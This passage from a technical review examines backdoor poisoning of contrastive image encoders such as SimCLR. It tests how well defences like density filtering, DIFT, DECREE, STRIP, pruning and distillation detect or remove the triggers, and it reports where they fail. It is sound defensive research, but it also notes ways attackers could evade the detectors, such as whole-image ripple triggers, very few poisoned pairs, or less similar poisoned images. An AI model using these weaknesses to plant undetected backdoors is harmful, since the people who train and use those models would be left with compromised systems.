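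The paper then tests defences that rely on the poisoned images standing out. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which also struggled to find poisoned image-caption pairs, removes the images that the model learns fastest. SCAn checks whether the features of each class look like a mixture of two groups. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign images from all other classes to it, and flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small change. The table compares supervised models with SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10, using CTRL's ripple or a patch as the trigger.

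| Measurement | Ripple, supervised | Ripple, SimCLR | Patch, supervised | Patch, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images that SCAn finds, with 2% false alarms | 68.0% | 28.0% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse score, with an alarm above 2 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

In a ripple test, Anti-Backdoor Learning removed 1% of the data. The poisoning rate was also 1%, so it could have removed every poisoned image. It found 92.8% of them in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training.

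These results support the argument less consistently than the paper's conclusions suggest. SCAn found 76.7% of the images with a patch in contrastive training, only about nine points fewer than in supervised training. That conflicts with the paper's claim that the differences don't depend on the type of trigger. Neural Cleanse also missed the ripple in the supervised model, where its score of 1.47 was below the alarm level, so part of its failure comes from the ripple rather than from contrastive learning.

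How quickly the model learns an image also gives some indication of whether the image is poisoned. When Anti-Backdoor Learning removed 5% of the data, it caught 39.6% of the poisoned images, about eight times as many as random selection would. The paper attributes the higher detection rate mainly to the low poisoning rate. But a trainer who removed 20% of the data would still miss more than a third of the poisoned images, so the signal is too weak to use alone.

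### Can a trainer find the poison by its density?

The same paper reports that poisoned images can still be identified by their distance from each other. They lie near clean images of the target class, but they are much closer together than clean images of one class usually are. In a SimCLR encoder, triggered images had the smallest average distance from each other. On a scale that sets this distance to 0, every clean class had an average distance of at least 0.56.

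A trainer can therefore train an encoder on the suspect data, compute the features of every image and remove the densest groups. The researchers found these groups with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that looks for groups of at least a chosen size whose members lie close together, and then trained a new encoder on the remaining images. Without the defence, the SimCLR encoder had an ASR of 98.3% and a clean accuracy of 82.1% on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate.

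| Poisoning rate | Minimum group setting | Poisoned images found | Clean images removed | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A few missed images can preserve much of the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the filter missed about 30 of 2,500 poisoned images with the smaller group setting and about 55 with the larger one, but the ASR was three times as high with the larger setting. The smaller setting discarded about 5,000 clean images at either poisoning rate. A trainer who didn't know which images were poisoned would have no easy way to choose between the settings.

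OPTICS, another clustering algorithm, is less sensitive to these settings. It found 99.6% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate without removing any clean ones. But it took 1.5 hours on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, use density during training instead of starting again afterwards. After each epoch, their program measures the distance from each image's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, d_k. The local density is:

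$$\rho_i=\frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}$$

If the distance is 0.2 for one image and 1 for another, the first has five times the density. The program takes the densest images as suspects and then narrows them down:

1. It compares each suspect with ten known clean images from every class. A clean image should lie close to those of at least one class, so the program clears such suspects and keeps the ones that are far from every class.
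2. It keeps only the images that remain suspects from one epoch to the next, until the list stops changing.
3. It extends the list to unlabelled images with similar features, because the earlier steps are strict and miss many poisoned images.

The program then repairs the encoder by training it briefly on the suspects with a loss that pushes their vectors apart:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

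Each x is the vector of one of the n suspects. The formula omits a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The first term increases the distance between suspects, and the second prevents the encoder from doing this simply by making every vector longer. Ordinary training then continues without the suspects.

The table compares DIFT with density filtering, both alone and combined with a pruning method that removes suspicious parts of the network. Each cell gives the ASR of CTRL's ripple, then clean accuracy, for SimCLR encoders at a 1% poisoning rate.

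| Dataset | No defence | Filtering and retraining | Filtering, retraining and pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% / 87.4% | 47.4% / 87.0% | 13.1% / 86.0% | 2.0% / 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% / 49.4% | 74.7% / 47.9% | 35.3% / 46.1% | 0.7% / 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% / 50.2% | 37.1% / 46.0% | 19.2% / 45.1% | 5.3% / 45.9% |

DIFT also reduced the ASR to 5.2% or less with MoCo and BYOL on all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues report that it also works against the patch attack and CorruptEncoder. Without the brief repair step, the ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was still 86.4%, so removing poisoned images partway through training is not enough to remove the backdoor.

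### Are the triggered images entangled or separate?

DIFT's success complicates the argument about entanglement. Its first filtering step works because poisoned images are unusually far from the clean examples of every class, including the target class. If poisoned images were thoroughly mixed with clean images of the target class, this step would miss them.

Both findings could still be right, because the entanglement ratio counts nearest neighbours, while DIFT measures distances. A tight group of triggered images at the edge of the dog region could be closer to many dogs than cats or lorries are, but farther from them than a normal dog is. A downstream classifier would still label the group as dogs. The encoders may also differ, because DIFT examines them partway through training.

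The evidence suggests that defences fail if they rely on poisoned images being learned early or forming an obvious second group within a class. Defences that measure density can work, at least against attacks that make triggered images very similar to one another.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that backdoor training brings vectors together, but it adds little to the measurements. The part of their bound that depends on the poison is:

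$$(1-\gamma^2)D+\frac{\gamma^2D}{C}$$

γ is the poisoning rate, D is the largest possible distance between two inputs, and C describes how much the attack brings inputs together. At a poisoning rate of 1%, γ² is 0.0001, so even an extremely strong backdoor lowers this part by at most 0.01%. Their more specific claim, that triggered images cluster in feature space, assumes from the start that a trigger brings their vectors closer together.

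Density filtering also needs enough poisoned images to form a group. Targeted poisoning of CLIP worked with three image-caption pairs, far fewer than the 30 that the more sensitive DBSCAN setting requires. An attacker who expected a density check might also try to make the poisoned images less alike. DIFT uses ten clean examples per class, which are easy to collect for CIFAR-10, but a trainer with millions of scraped images may not know which classes the data contains.

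PatchSearch, which Ajinkya Tejankar and colleagues published in 2023, looks for the trigger itself. The trainer groups the training images by their features, then searches them for a small region that moves other images into its source image's group when pasted onto them. A trigger patch should do this to many different images, unlike an ordinary region such as a dog's ear. The method needs the training images but no labels. A trigger that covers the whole image, such as a ripple, would be much harder to find this way because no small region contains all of it.

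In Wang and colleagues' tests, ADCA still had an attack success rate of 88.3% to 91.1% after PatchSearch was applied. These results are weak evidence of how well PatchSearch protects someone with a single scraped dataset, because ADCA divides its trigger among several clients and a federated server doesn't normally have the images that PatchSearch needs.

### Testing a finished encoder for a trigger

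A user can test an encoder without its training data by trying to reconstruct the trigger. DECREE, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a small pattern t that makes different images look alike to the encoder. In simplified form, it solves:

$$\min_t\ -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(f(x_i\oplus t),f(x_j\oplus t)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(t)$$

DECREE searches for a pattern that makes the encoder give similar vectors to all images containing it, and it penalises large patterns. Almost any encoder will give a dog and a lorry similar vectors if the same patch covers most of both pictures. If a tiny patch has the same effect, the encoder probably contains a backdoor. The method needs some images but no labels, and the user doesn't have to guess the target class.

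Neural Cleanse runs a search like DECREE's on a finished classifier, so it can find a backdoor only if the user's task includes the backdoor's target class. Wang and colleagues gave both methods between 1% and 15% of the training data and report that neither detected HPE. DECREE's search favours small patterns, so it should suit HPE's trigger, which is a small patch. A ripple should be harder to find because it covers every pixel.

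A user can also check images as they arrive. STRIP overlays other pictures on an image and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary. If the predictions barely change, a trigger may be controlling them. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, STRIP caught 2.0% of the images with CTRL's ripple at a false alarm rate of 2.0%, so it did no better than chance.

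Beatrix measures how far an image's features deviate from those of clean images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it clearly separated BadEncoder's triggered images from clean ones but only partly separated HPE's triggered images. DeDe trains a second network to reconstruct images from their features and looks for images whose reconstructions show something different from the original. According to Zhu and colleagues, training this network requires an extra dataset, which may be hard to obtain in practice.

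HPE may be easier to notice with GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. When Wang and colleagues used it, the highlighted areas looked normal on clean images, but on triggered images the network focused on the patch and ignored the rest. They present these results as evidence that HPE is hard to detect, but a person who inspected a triggered image this way might notice the focus on the patch. Checking every image would take a lot of work.

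### Removing a backdoor from the weights

A user who suspects a backdoor can try to remove the parts of the network that produce it. Fine-pruning runs clean images through the network and deletes units that rarely respond, on the assumption that the backdoor uses units that aren't needed for clean images. In a supervised model backdoored with CTRL's ripple, deleting about 240 units reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, the ASR and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required deleting almost every unit.

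Removing whole layers doesn't separate them either. The table shows the results of cutting an encoder short and training a classifier on the output of an earlier block of layers.

| Last block kept | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Stage 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Stage 4, block 2 (complete encoder) | 83.1% | 86.4% |

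Bringing the ASR near 10%, the level of chance, would reduce accuracy by almost 19 points. These results are the strongest support for the claim that the encoder processes the trigger and the target class's features together.

A form of pruning that needs no images works better. It estimates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify a small change in its input, then removes the channels with unusually high values. A subtle trigger must strongly affect the features, so it may depend on such channels. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, adding this step to density filtering reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 47.4% to 13.1% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 74.7% to 35.3% and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. These figures don't show how well pruning would work alone, which is how a user with no training data to filter would have to use it.

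Distillation replaces the suspect encoder instead of editing it. The user trains a new encoder, the student, to reproduce the old encoder's similarities between images, using only clean images. This training doesn't include the old encoder's responses to the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. Saha and colleagues proposed this defence along with their patch attack and found that it neutralised the attack. It needs no labels, but a small or narrow collection of clean images is likely to produce a weaker encoder.

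Entanglement should hinder distillation less than it hinders pruning, because distillation doesn't require the user to find the units that respond to the trigger. But the images used for distillation must be clean. If the user collects them from the same websites as the original trainer, some may be poisoned and teach the student the backdoor again.

A 2025 repair based on weight symmetry also uses a small set of clean data. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs. The user can therefore make a copy of the encoder that behaves identically but has very different weights. They then use the clean data to find a curved path between the two sets of weights along which the encoder still works on clean images, and choose a point partway along it. Nothing in this search preserves the encoder's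 response to the trigger, so the backdoor may weaken.
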